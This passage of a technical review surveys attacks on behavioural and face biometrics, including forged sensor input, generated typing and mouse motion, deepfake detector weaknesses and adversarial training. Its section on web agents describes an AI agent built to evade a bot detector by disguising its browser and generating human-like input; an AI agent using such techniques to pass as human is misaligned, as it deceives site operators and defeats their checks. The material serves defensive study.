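The attack requires a way to submit features directly. That may be possible if the phone calculates the features and sends them to a server, a design that uses less data and reveals less about the user than sending raw recordings. Attackers may still succeed if the server calculates the features itself. When the researchers generated random swipe recordings and processed them in the usual way, the touch models accepted between 18% and 45% of them.

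To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues filled the empty space during training with random points, mostly away from the owner's average, and labelled them as impostors. This cut the acceptance of random points to 4% or less for every gait and touch model. The FAR rose for two of the touch models, most clearly for the neural network, from 32.5% to 37.5%. Random swipe recordings still passed up to 44% of the time because their features fell in a tiny area that the added points almost never covered. Adding some of these recordings to the training data cut their acceptance rate to 1% or less.

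Training with random input protected each model against the same kinds of input. The researchers didn't test the models against a forger who starts from population statistics and searches among inputs close to the owner's behaviour.

A distance-based check, like the one in the typing example, avoids most of the problem because it accepts only points near the owner's profile. In a simulation, such a check accepted almost no random points, but its equal error rate was higher than the other models'. Zhao and colleagues expect a similar benefit from some one-class models but leave testing this to future work.

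### How false sensor data reaches an app

An attacker who wants to submit invented behaviour has to get it past the real sensors. One way is to compromise the hardware. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a compromised touchscreen component could add its own touches. It is easier to use software.

WhiteLie is an Android privacy tool that lets a user give an app false data, such as a fake location, instead of refusing permission and losing the app's features. An app normally gets real sensor readings from the operating system. WhiteLie alters the app while it is running so that its requests for readings go through WhiteLie's code, which can return a value the user chooses. The app then processes that value as if it came from the sensor.

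Yadav and colleagues tried this with 70 apps on one model of phone. WhiteLie supplied false data for 78% of the apps' 678 permissions, and the apps didn't use the rest during the 20-minute tests. None crashed. The researchers say Google's Play Integrity service can't detect the changes, because they exist only in the phone's working memory. WhiteLie also doesn't need deep control of the operating system, which many apps look for as a sign of tampering.

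The same technique threatens motion checks during a selfie, as well as continuous authentication, which often relies on motion sensors, touch data or the microphone. An attacker would need convincing readings to feed the app, and could use ones recorded while the owner was using the phone. Yadav and colleagues name two published schemes that WhiteLie can bypass, one based on gestures and the other on sound from two microphones. The 78% figure counts permissions for which apps accepted false data, most of them unrelated to authentication, so it doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed.

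### Generated behaviour and AI agents

Generative models can produce convincing behavioural data in any quantity. *DMTG* (2024) used a diffusion model to draw mouse paths between two chosen points. The paths started slowly and accelerated differently in different directions, as human movements do. The paper reports that this reduced detection in the researchers' own tests and on commercial CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

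Forged movement can be realistic without matching the victim's. Wandji Piugie trained a generator on typing samples, and on phone-motion data from 30 people. A verifier's EER rose from 4.9% on the real typing to 12.5% on the synthetic typing. For phone motion, it rose from 3.6% to 14.9%. The synthetic-data EERs measure how well the verifier could tell one synthetic user from another, not how often an attack would succeed. The increase suggests that the generator lost some of what makes each person distinctive, which would make its output less useful for impersonation.

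Generated behaviour can also be used to pass as human without imitating a particular person, and AI agents that operate websites by themselves have made this use a more pressing concern. In August 2025, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* still described typing and mouse traces as hard for agents to fake consistently. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that operate phones. Their decisions vary as people's do, but their touches are often mechanical.

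Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026), in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, built an agent without that weakness. It combines a browser that hides signs of automation with separate generators for mouse movement and typing. The typing generator first chooses which keys to press, including mistakes and corrections, and then the gaps between them:

p(keys, gaps | text) = ∫ p(z) × p(keys | text, z) × p(gaps | keys, z) dz

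The variable z represents a typing style. The agent draws one z at random and uses it for both steps, so the mistakes and pauses seem to come from the same typist. To imitate a particular victim, an attacker would have to work out that person's z from samples, a harder task than the one in the study.

The researchers tested the agent on a published detector, with 30 sessions for each setup. The detector classed none of the sessions as human when the agent used ordinary automated input, but all 30 when it used generated typing and mouse movement. Generated mouse movement alone had almost the same effect, while generated typing alone made little difference because the cursor still jumped instantly from place to place.

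This result reflects the detector's limits as much as the agent's ability. The detector counts cursor activity but doesn't measure its speed or acceleration, and a freely available mouse tool fooled it just as well. The paper also reports that classifiers trained for the purpose had much more trouble distinguishing the agent's behaviour from a person's than they had with existing tools. On 80 tasks at live websites, the agent reached the page in 71, or 89%. The best earlier system managed 77%, but its developers tested it on a different date. Those figures measure access to a page and depend heavily on the disguised browser, so they don't show how a bank's behavioural check would perform.

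Detectors can also look for faults in how the input arrives. Earlier in 2026, *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* examined agents that used generated mouse paths or replayed human ones. Nilforushan and colleagues say these sessions were detectable because they lacked the low-level pointer events that a real mouse produces. Even replays of genuine human movements were caught. The newer agent sends its input through the browser's normal channels, which removes that clue. The researchers found that changing only the browser or only the behaviour left the agent detectable. They suggest that defenders look at the timing between actions, where the agent still differed from people.

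### Liveness tests for keystrokes

A liveness test for keystrokes has to decide whether a person produced the timings, whoever that person is. The simplest tests rely on the fact that human typing is irregular. One measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between keystrokes divided by their mean:

δ = σ / μ

For intervals of 100, 120, 140 and 440 milliseconds, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is about 139, so δ is 0.70. A program that waits between 180 and 220 milliseconds each time has a δ below 0.1.

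Condrey tested this measure on 13,000 sessions of human typing and 5,000 of simulated automatic typing. A threshold of 0.269 separated them perfectly. Condrey then forged typing in three ways: by drawing intervals at random from real human data, by matching the average and spread of human typing with adjustments for each pair of letters, and by training a small neural network on human sessions. The table shows the results as the threshold rises.

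| Threshold for δ | Real people rejected | Random human intervals accepted | Matched statistics accepted | Neural network accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 1.3% | 97.8% | 44.0% | 85.6% |
| 0.80 | 16.3% | 3.5% | 0% | 59.0% |
| 1.00 | 52.7% | 0% | 0% | 31.2% |

No threshold stops the neural network without rejecting a large share of real people. Five classifiers that used seven timing features did no better, accepting at least 99.8% of the forgeries.

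But Condrey had trained those classifiers only to distinguish people from crude automation, with no careful forgeries in the training data, and the forgeries did differ from human typing. When people type, a long interval is slightly more likely to be followed by another long one, with a correlation of 0.087 between neighbouring intervals. The first two forgeries had almost no such correlation, while the neural network's was too high, at 0.150. Condrey notes that a forger could correct this too.

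Lotto and colleagues trained their detectors on forgeries. They studied USB devices that imitate keyboards and type commands, where the defence must also determine whether a human is typing. They replaced the timings in 18,816 sessions of human typing with artificial ones from several kinds of generator. Some generators drew timings at random, others used statistics about the person whose session they replaced, and two were neural networks. The detectors received only how long each key was held down and the gap before the next.

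A detector trained on one generator recognised that generator's output well, with an AUC above 0.9 after 70 keystrokes, but often failed on others. A detector trained on a mixture of four generators had an AUC above 0.9 on most generators, but only about 0.71 on two fairly simple ones, one of which just picks pairs of hold and gap times from the pooled human data. Detectors trained on certain simpler statistical generators also recognised the neural networks' output, while detectors trained on the neural networks often failed to recognise the output of those simpler generators. A forger may therefore gain more by using an unusual method than an advanced one.

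This explains much of the difference between the two studies. Condrey's forgeries passed because the detectors had no examples of careful forgery, and Lotto and colleagues' detectors did well mainly on the kinds of forgery they had been trained on. Neither result shows how well a detector would work against a new generator built to defeat it.

González and colleagues, who released the typing data in 2022, had already proposed a second check for keystroke systems to detect forgeries whose timings are too smoothly distributed. They also found that attackers with timings from the victim were more dangerous than those with only general data.

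The tests with USB-style typing used only stored data. Real devices and operating systems add small delays, which could expose a forgery or hide it. The researchers used separate sessions for training and testing but didn't say that they also used separate people, so the detectors may do worse on someone new. Seventy keystrokes is far more than a typical password contains, and accuracy was clearly lower with 10, so the detectors are better suited to longer typing than to a login.

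A perfect detector of artificial timings would still accept a human imitator, and it might also accept a replay.

### Why typing rhythm can't show who composed a text

Some researchers have proposed using keystroke timing to catch students who submit AI-written essays. Pasted text has no typing rhythm, so it is easy to detect. A student can avoid detection by reading the essay from another screen and typing it out, in which case both the typing rhythm and the typist's identity are genuine.

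Condrey gives a mathematical version of the argument. Assume that the timings depend only on the text and on how the person types. Then

P(timings | text, typist, composed) = P(timings | text, typist, copied)

If the two probabilities are always equal, the timings carry no information about whether the person composed the text. The proof is valid, but its result depends almost entirely on an assumption that isn't strictly true. People tend to pause longer while composing, and a detector might use those pauses.

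The size of the difference matters, and researchers often express it as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and are equally common, the lowest possible error rate from that one measure is Φ(−d/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. One study that used fixed phrases found a d of 1.28, which gives a minimum error rate of 26%. For essays, the difference in δ was only 0.14, which gives a minimum of 47%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

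In the essay comparison, people copied AI-written text in 34 sessions and composed their own in 37. All 34 copied essays passed as human typing. The sample is small, and the error rates apply to a single measure of rhythm. A detector that used the position and length of every pause might do better, but a student could add pauses or rewrite parts of the essay while typing.

Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, recommends collecting evidence other than typing rhythm. One method is to record revisions, because people composing a text often delete or rewrite phrases and go back to earlier sentences, while people copying one mostly correct typing errors. A system could also interrupt writers to ask about their argument. Both methods are more intrusive than measuring rhythm, and a determined cheat could fake revisions.

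Banks face a related problem when a fraudster persuades a customer over the phone to make a payment. The customer types the details on their own device in their usual rhythm, so a typing check correctly identifies them, but the payment still goes to the fraudster.

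## Passive deepfake and liveness detectors on attacks they were not trained on

The typing detectors that Lotto and colleagues trained on one generator often failed on another, and face detectors have the same weakness. A passive detector scores a picture or video without requiring the customer to do anything. Deepfake detectors look for traces of synthesis or editing, while liveness detectors look for signs of a print, screen or mask. Attackers choose which fake to submit, so a detector's performance on fakes like those in its training data is a poor guide to how well it will protect a bank.

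### What passive detectors measure

| Cue | Where it comes from | Attacks that may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Blending edge | A swapped face differs in colour or texture from the frame around it | Reenactment and fully generated video |
| Frequency pattern | A generator enlarges a small grid of numbers into a picture | Output of generators that enlarge differently |
| Flicker | A generator makes each frame separately | Newer methods that process frames together |
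| Skin and screen texture | Paper, screens and masks reflect light differently from skin | Injected video |

Generators can leave a frequency pattern when they enlarge a picture. Suppose a generator doubles the width of a row containing the values 3 and 7 by copying each one, which gives 3, 3, 7, 7. The values can now change only at every second pixel. Across a whole picture, this regularity appears as a peak in the Fourier transform, which separates the picture into coarse and fine repeating patterns. Real generators enlarge pictures more smoothly, but they can still leave a pattern that people don't notice. *RobustSora* (2025) describes such patterns as specific to particular models, so a detector that relies on one generator's pattern may miss another generator's fakes.

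### When a detector learns the dataset

Training rewards a detector for separating real examples from fake ones, even if it relies on an accidental difference between them. Dataset makers often produce fakes by altering real videos and saving them again. *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data* (2026) points out that this changes the compression statistics even if the alteration covers only a small part of the picture. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) cites a case in which image detectors had learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size, because the real and generated pictures in a popular benchmark differed in both. The people shown can be another such difference. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), detectors did worse when the real and fake videos showed the same people.

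*When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) examined one such shortcut by running 16 published detectors on real conversations and comparing clips of the same person speaking and silent. In the largest of the three collections tested, every detector tended to rate the silent clips as more suspicious. The probability that a silent clip scored higher than a speaking one ranged from 52% to 86% across detectors, where 50% would mean no effect. With thresholds set on the same collection, the typical detector wrongly flagged 7.4% of silent clips and 2.8% of speaking clips as fake.

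The likely source is FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset of 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes. All 16 detectors had used at least its real videos in training. Mouths in its fakes typically move about 79% as much as mouths in its real videos. Also, only about ten of the 2,142 real training clips the researchers measured had as little mouth movement as a typical silent clip from the conversations. When they retrained one detector using only fakes from a method that barely changes mouth movement, the probability fell to 52%, compared with 78% when they used only fakes from a method that reduces it.

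An attacker could also exploit this shortcut. The researchers animated the lips in existing fakes, and the same detector caught 93.5% of them with the lips still but only 50.3% with twice the natural movement. The bias matters for honest customers because a silent selfie check films them with their lips still, which raises their fake scores. However, the study used conversations, not selfies.

The dataset's own test videos don't reveal the problem, because they have the same imbalance. Cascone and colleagues adjusted the final layer of eight detectors to remove most of the bias. For seven of them, the AUC on the FaceForensics++ test changed by at most 0.0012.

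### Self-made fakes and pretrained networks

One way to keep a detector from learning the artefacts of a particular generator is to make its training fakes without one. *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022) describes a method, SBI, that makes each fake from a single real photo. It makes two copies that differ slightly in properties such as colour or sharpness, then blends part of one into the other through a slightly distorted mask. The person and pose stay the same, so the detector has to find the mismatch at the blend. This should help against any face swap that leaves a similar mismatch, but it is less likely to teach the detector the signs of a reenactment or a fully generated video.

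Another approach starts with a large network that has already learned general visual features from many pictures. Developers then train only a small part of it on deepfakes, so it is less able to memorise a dataset. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) introduced GenD, which adjusts the network's normalisation layers (the parts that rescale numbers as they pass through) and trains a new classifier on top. Retraining the whole network led to rapid overfitting. The version of GenD built on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on four older datasets.

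Much of this success may come from the pretrained network. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) left such a network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.797 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps, reenactments and talking faces from 22 methods. Of the eight specialised detectors in the comparison, the best scored 0.830 and the others between 0.675 and 0.723. The researchers suspect that such benchmarks partly reward general visual understanding rather than the ability to recognise forgery. But 0.797 is the best layer's result, and a classifier using layer 11 scored only 0.483. A developer who couldn't choose the layer by its test results might do much worse.

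### Results on newer fakes

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected videos, sound recordings and images that people had flagged as possible deepfakes on social media or a detection website in 2024. Three open-source video detectors had AUCs of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.87 on their original test data, but only 0.63, 0.51 and 0.50 on the collection's 45 hours of video. (The paper gives the average drop for video as 50%, but these figures imply about 41%.) After retraining on 60% of the collection, the best of the three reached an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 75% on the rest. The best commercial video detector had an accuracy of 78%.

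Poor tuning explained part of the gap for still images. With better tuning, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) raised the accuracy of a simple detector built on a pretrained network from 63% to 81%, close to the best commercial image detector's 82%. The collection is also unusually hard because people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves, and it includes altered objects and backgrounds that would not matter in a selfie check.

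Detectors also do badly on clips from the newest video generators. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested nine recent detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on 2,420 clips from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the AUCs of five of the detectors.

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.923 | 0.631 |
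| GenD, Perception Encoder version | 0.899 | 0.697 |
| GenD, CLIP version | 0.852 | 0.542 |
| Effort | 0.787 | 0.440 |

The 0.697 was the best result of all nine. On clips from one generator, Grok Imagine, Effort's AUC was 0.136, so it usually rated the fakes as less suspicious than real videos. Reversing its scores wouldn't solve the problem, because it ranked clips from some other generators the right way round.

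The Celeb-DF++ column is more relevant to a bank worried about live face swaps, and its scores are much higher. DF26 contains only fully generated video, and one of its open-source generators needed about 33 minutes to make a five-second clip, which is too slow for live use. Such clips could still threaten a passive check that accepts prepared video, especially since some generators can start from a photo of a real person.

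Training a detector on newer fakes can help, depending on which generator made them. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on a small set of clips from a single generator. With HunyuanVideo clips, its average AUC on the remaining scenarios rose from 0.760 to 0.823, and it did much better on several commercial generators it had not been trained on. Retraining on LTX clips instead lowered the average to 0.723.

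Human reviewers would not reliably catch the fakes that detectors miss. Volunteers recognised 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and accepted 76% of the real videos. They recognised 20 of 46 clips made with InSwapper, the face-swap model in the Brno tests. People and detectors also miss different fakes. Volunteers caught 25% of the clips that LTX made from a starting picture, while three of the detectors separated those clips from real ones with AUCs of about 0.80 to 0.84.

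Liveness detectors also perform worse on datasets they weren't trained on. *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier detector with an error rate of about 4% on the kind of data it was trained on and about 40% on another dataset. These figures average the false acceptance and false rejection rates, so random guessing would give 50%. The paper's own model averaged 99.9% accuracy after training on several datasets combined, but that result doesn't measure performance on a dataset left out of training.

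Xu and colleagues conclude that single-image liveness models suit only low-value transactions on a trusted camera, because they check only for flaws in the picture.

### How compression moves the threshold

JPEG and video compression discard fine detail, which may include the blending edges and frequency patterns that detectors use. Compression can also change the scores a detector gives to real videos. The detector may still rank most fakes above most real videos, so its AUC barely changes, but its old threshold may reject far too many genuine customers or miss most attacks.

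*RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) reports that a liveness model called AENet, at its standard threshold, flagged 61% of real human frames in a lossless format but 3% after JPEG compression at quality 75. AENet had trained on JPEG images, so the lossless frames were unfamiliar to it.

How often a detector flags real photos as fake can depend heavily on the data used to set its threshold. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) tested twelve detectors on 9,115 real smartphone photos from the web. One of them, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of the photos with a threshold set on older generated images and 39.1% with a threshold set on modern ones. The first threshold was no use in practice because UnivFD caught almost no modern fakes with it. None of the twelve detectors had an AUC above 0.624 on the modern images.

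The researchers wanted to test whether the heavy image processing in newer phones makes real photos look generated. Only two detectors flagged more real photos as generated when the phone used heavier processing, and four flagged fewer. But almost none of the photos came from phones released after 2020, and most showed scenes unlike a selfie, so these false-alarm rates don't apply directly to a bank's customers.

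A bank can reduce the problem by setting the threshold on videos from its own app, but customers' phones and connections will still vary. Beauty filters add more variation and can weaken deepfake detectors, according to Husseini's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Face authentication in the deepfake era*. Husseini proposes giving detectors raw camera data, before filters and compression change it. An app that receives uncompressed pictures could also look for traces of earlier compression, which would suggest an injected recording. That only works if the app can trust the phone to deliver the camera's own data.

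### A talking robot in front of the camera

Chen and Xu asked how detectors respond to RoboFake, their name for a humanoid robot face presented as a real person. The video is unedited footage of a solid object under real light, so it has no blending edge or generator pattern. Unlike a mask on a stand, the robot can talk and react.

They tested six deepfake detectors and three liveness models, all publicly available, on recordings of a robot that moves its lips in time with speech. The main material was 39 clips of the physical robot speaking three sentences. For comparison, they had 13 clips of the same robot saying the same sentences, synthesised by a talking-face generator. They also had a separate, less processed ten-second recording of the physical robot.

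The researchers set each threshold so that the model flagged 5% of frames from real FaceForensics++ videos. The robot clips had been cropped, resized and compressed several times, which might have raised their scores. To check this, they put 140 real human videos through similar steps. The table shows the share of frames flagged.

| Model | Processed humans | Physical robot, 39 clips | Physical robot, separate clip | Synthesised robot |
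|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deepfake detectors* | | | | |
| Xception | 10.3% | 46.7% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 11.0% | 6.4% | 0% | 21.2% |
| F3Net | 14.7% | 96.7% | 100% | 81.2% |
| SRM | 11.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% |
| SBI | 6.7% | 4.4% | 99.1% | 56.6% |
| Effort | 10.9% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 100% |
| *Liveness models* | | | | |
| MiniFASNet | 14.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AENet | 4.9% | 98.2% | 0% | 25.1% |
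| MN3 | 5.5% | 18.3% | 0% | 34.9% |

Three of the six deepfake detectors flagged 97% to 100% of the frames in the main robot clips, while EfficientNet-B4 and SBI flagged robots less often than humans. Processing alone raised the false alarm rate above 5% for all six, but not by nearly enough to explain the high rates on the robot. Because the robot's head was turned about 30 degrees from the camera, the researchers also selected human frames at a similar angle, and the detectors flagged 5% to 20% of them.

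To find out which part of the picture mattered, Chen and Xu covered either the face or the background with grey. All six detectors still separated the robot from humans when only the face was visible, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95. When only the background was visible, no detector had an AUC above 0.61, so something about the face was raising the scores.

Comparing synthesised and filmed clips of the robot helped show whether the detectors were responding to forgery. If they were, they should have rated the synthesised robot as more suspicious. With only the face visible, EfficientNet-B4, F3Net and SRM rated the filmed robot as more suspicious. Chen and Xu conclude that today's detectors flag the robot because its face doesn't look human.

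The evidence for this is strongest for those three detectors. Effort, Xception and SBI rated the synthesised face as more suspicious, so they may respond to synthesis as well as to the robot's appearance. Chen and Xu also argue that the detectors would have agreed more if they had been finding a real trace of forgery. That argument is weaker, because the detectors use different cues and often disagree about ordinary deepfakes too. A direct test would need robots with increasingly lifelike faces, but the researchers had only one robot, which no one would mistake for a person.

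Compression made the detectors less reliable. At JPEG quality 75, the threshold that gave Effort a 5% false-alarm rate rose from 0.70 to 0.85, while the robot's average score stayed at 0.83. Effort therefore flagged only 33.2% of robot frames, down from 99.9%, although it still scored most of them higher than human frames. The share of robot frames that Xception flagged fell from 46.7% to 9.4% at quality 90, a much milder setting.

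Among the liveness models, MiniFASNet detected every frame of the physical robot, with or without compression. It also flagged 14% of the processed human frames, which would be far too many for a bank. It analyses a wide area around the face, so it may have reacted partly to the robot's neck and cables. AENet and MN3 were trained on the same liveness dataset and distinguished its real and spoofed test images almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.996, yet both missed every frame of the separate robot clip. MiniFASNet had an AUC of only 0.84 on that dataset, so a buyer relying on the standard test would have chosen the wrong model for this attack.

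The robot didn't have a victim's face, and the study didn't include face matching, so the study doesn't show that a robot could pass a bank's whole check. Chen and Xu expect detectors to flag fewer robots as the faces become more lifelike. They also expect robots to pass checks that ask for a movement, and think checking for signs of a living body, such as a pulse, would be a better defence. They didn't test any of these predictions directly.

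### Comparing the video with the registered photo

A bank has something that a general deepfake detector lacks: a photo of the person the customer claims to be. Amada and colleagues use it to look for changes of identity within the video. Their detector converts each frame into an embedding with a face-recognition network, then calculates two differences:

difference from the photo = f(frame t) − f(registered photo)

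change between frames = f(frame t + 1) − f(frame t)

If the photo's embedding is (2, 1, 2) and two successive frames give (2, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 2), the differences from the photo are (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and the change between frames is (−1, 0, 1). A second network analyses these differences over 64 frames and decides whether they vary as they would for a real person. A matcher accepts any frame whose embedding is close enough to the photo's, but this detector can also respond to a face whose embedding stays that close but fluctuates between frames.

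The researchers trained it on KoDF, a Korean deepfake dataset, and compared it with an SBI detector trained on the same data. They also tested an older detector, the Identity Consistency Transformer (ICT), with and without reference pictures. The table gives the AUCs.

| Test data | Registered-photo detector | SBI | ICT without reference | ICT with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoDF | 0.957 | 0.954 | Not tested | Not tested |
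| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.759 | 0.837 | 0.806 | 0.961 |
| DFD | 0.853 | 0.927 | 0.868 | 0.972 |
| DFDC preview | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.629 | 0.620 |

The new detector did worse than SBI on two of three unfamiliar datasets and equally well on the third. Elsewhere the paper reports scores for it of 0.926 on DFD and 0.906 on DFDC preview in what appears to be the same setup, so the comparisons on those two datasets are uncertain. The new detector did better than SBI on poor-quality images. The strongest blur lowered its AUC on Celeb-DF v2 by 0.043, while SBI's fell by 0.290, to close to chance.

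Adding the registered photo raised the new detector's AUC on KoDF only from 0.942 to 0.954, while using a better face-recognition network raised it from 0.814 to 0.954. Reference pictures helped ICT more, with large gains on two of the three datasets, but they didn't help on the degraded videos in DFDC preview.

The method assumes that the registered photo is genuine, so it depends on the bank's document check. If a fraudster opens an account with a forged document that carries a generated face, the video and the photo can show the same invented person, and comparing them may reveal nothing. The researchers took their reference pictures from other videos of the same people, so they didn't test how well the detector performs with an old passport portrait.

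## Adversarial training and what it protects against

A detector trained on newer fakes, or one that compares the video with the registered photo, can still fail when an attacker alters pixels to fool that particular model. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer runs such attacks on the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly.

### One round of training

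Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss low. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the model is about an input x whose correct label is y. Adversarial training uses the worst loss that an attacker can cause within a budget e:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + d, y) over every d with |dᵢ| ≤ e ]

The attacker chooses the change d that maximises the loss, and the developer chooses the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. Nobody can find the true maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as the projected-gradient method (PGD) described earlier.

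Suppose a simple detector calculates a suspicion score by adding two cues, one coarse and one fine, with weights of 1 and 4. A fake with cue values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.5 + 0.8, or 1.3, which gives a loss of 0.24 under the common formula ln(1 + exp(−score)). A round of adversarial training starts with an attack on the detector at its current weights. With a budget of 0.1 per cue, the attack lowers both cues by 0.1, which cuts the score to 0.8 and raises the loss to 0.37. The developer then adds the altered fake to the training batch, still labelled as a fake, and updates the weights to reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 1, the altered fake raises the coarse cue's weight by 0.12 and the fine cue's by 0.03, compared with 0.11 and 0.04 for the original fake.

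The attack removed a fifth of the coarse cue and half of the fine one, so training on the altered fake makes the detector rely more on the coarse cue. Training also changes the detector's weights, so the next round has to generate the altered fake again by attacking the new weights.

Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update requires ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the update itself.

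### Why accuracy on ordinary inputs can fall

A model may have to give up useful information to become robust. Suppose a detector can use 10,000 subtle cues, which average +0.02 for fakes and −0.02 for real pictures. Each cue varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so a single cue is little use, but a detector that averages them all is wrong only 2.3% of the time. If an attacker can lower every cue in a fake by 0.03, the detector will accept 84% of fakes as real.

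Now suppose there is also one coarse cue whose values for real and fake pictures are too far apart for a change of 0.03 to matter. A detector that uses only this cue is wrong 10% of the time, with or without the attack. Adversarial training favours this detector, although it makes four times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures.

Serrano and colleagues point out that deepfake detectors face this problem because they often depend on subtle traces that small changes can disrupt. A training method called TRADES lets the developer choose the balance between robustness and accuracy. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how much the model's output changes under attack. A larger penalty makes the model more robust but less accurate.

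### Training on known deepfakes

Adding deepfakes to the training data is data augmentation (enlarging the training set with extra or altered examples), not adversarial training in this sense. When a developer retrains a detector on clips from a new generator, the clips don't depend on the detector's weights. Retraining can teach the detector what the new generator's output looks like, but it doesn't search for the inputs on which the current model fails.

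A developer can avoid most of the computation that adversarial training adds by attacking an early version of the model once, saving the altered pictures and training a new version on them. However, the new version may have weaknesses that the saved pictures don't exploit.

### Face matchers

Adversarially trained matchers can resist altered photos well but reject a large share of genuine customers. Kim and colleagues tested four such matchers from RobFR, a library that grew out of *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (2020). The matchers covered each combination of two training methods, PGD and TRADES, and two face-recognition loss functions, ArcFace and CosFace. The table shows results at a FAR of 0.1%.

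| Matcher | Genuine pairs rejected | Altered photos accepted | Generated faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 61.1% | 2.3% | 0.5–4.0% |
| PGD, CosFace | 71.5% | 1.6% | 0.2–1.2% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 87.2% | 1.7% | 0.9–12.2% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 48.1% | 3.7% | 0.4–2.2% |

The attack that produced the altered photos used the matcher's scores to estimate the matcher's gradient over 20,000 iterations. The researchers' own method produced the generated faces without querying the matcher. The ranges cover faces generated with five different attributes.

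A matcher that rejects most genuine pairs will also reject most attacks, so the strict thresholds partly explain the low acceptance rates. With thresholds chosen for the best overall accuracy, the first matcher accepted 84% of genuine pairs, but also 7% of strangers and 9% to 40% of the generated faces. At those thresholds, the four matchers were about 71% to 90% accurate overall. Ordinary matchers exceed 99.8% on the same dataset, according to Kilany and Mahfouz. Differences in network design and training data may explain part of this gap.

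The researchers also tried the version of their attack that sends 100 queries to the target, and none of its faces passed at the strict thresholds. They suspect that adversarial training changes the matcher's similarity scores so much that an attacker can't combine them with embeddings from an ordinary matcher. If so, an attacker might do better with a local matcher trained the same way as the target. They didn't test this, or repeat the PGD attack used in training. The score-based attack did adapt to the scores the defended matcher returned, but it was not designed to defeat adversarial training.

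*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that provides a second, weaker comparison. An entry trained with PGD had an EER of 39.2% on unaltered pictures. The winner, which used an ordinary matcher and blurred each picture slightly before analysing it, had an EER of 4.1%. The organisers made impersonation pictures by attacking a public matcher with two gradient methods, then tested them on the entries. Between 6% and 20% of the pictures succeeded against the winner, and about 47% succeeded against the PGD-trained entry.

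The attacks raised the PGD-trained entry's EER by only about two percentage points, but its performance was already close to chance. The two entries also differed in network and training data, so the result is better evidence about that entry than about adversarial training in general. None of the attacks was tailored to an entry's defence.

### Deepfake detectors

The main question for deepfake detectors is whether training on one attack protects against others. Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors on three attacks: PGD, its one-step version FGSM, and FPBA, designed to fool deepfake detectors by altering pixels and frequency patterns. The table shows the average share of altered pictures that each group of detectors misclassified. The attacker used an undefended detector of the same design as the target.

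| Attack used in training | Tested with PGD | Tested with FGSM | Tested with FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| PGD | 0.1% | 31.1% | 29.5% |
| FGSM | 50.6% | 0.4% | 43.4% |
| FPBA | 52.3% | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Training on an attack almost eliminated that attack's success but left the detectors vulnerable to the others. In the PGD row, the PGD-trained detectors misclassified 31% of the FGSM pictures, even though FGSM is normally the weaker attack and had the same budget. A detector that could withstand every change within that budget would have resisted both attacks. The PGD-trained detectors had probably learned to recognise the pattern that PGD leaves in a picture.

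(The paper says that PGD training cut attack success from 99.6% to 20.2%. The second figure averages all three attacks, so the correct starting point is the undefended average of 85.7%.)

Adding more attacks to the training helped most when the test used those same attacks. When detectors were trained on two attacks and tested on the third, the third succeeded 30% to 36% of the time. More variety also helped against attackers who built their attacks on a different detector design. Their average success rate was 68.7% against undefended detectors and 20.1% after training on all three attacks. It fell to 6.2% when the training pictures came from attacks on all five designs.

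These gains disappeared on Celeb-DF, a face-swap collection that the detectors hadn't trained on. After the most varied training, attackers with a different detector design succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% before. Some kinds of training made the detectors clearly worse, and with FGSM alone the attackers' success rate rose to 66.0%. This rate counts every altered picture that a detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong anyway, so it partly reflects how poorly the detectors did on Celeb-DF to begin with.

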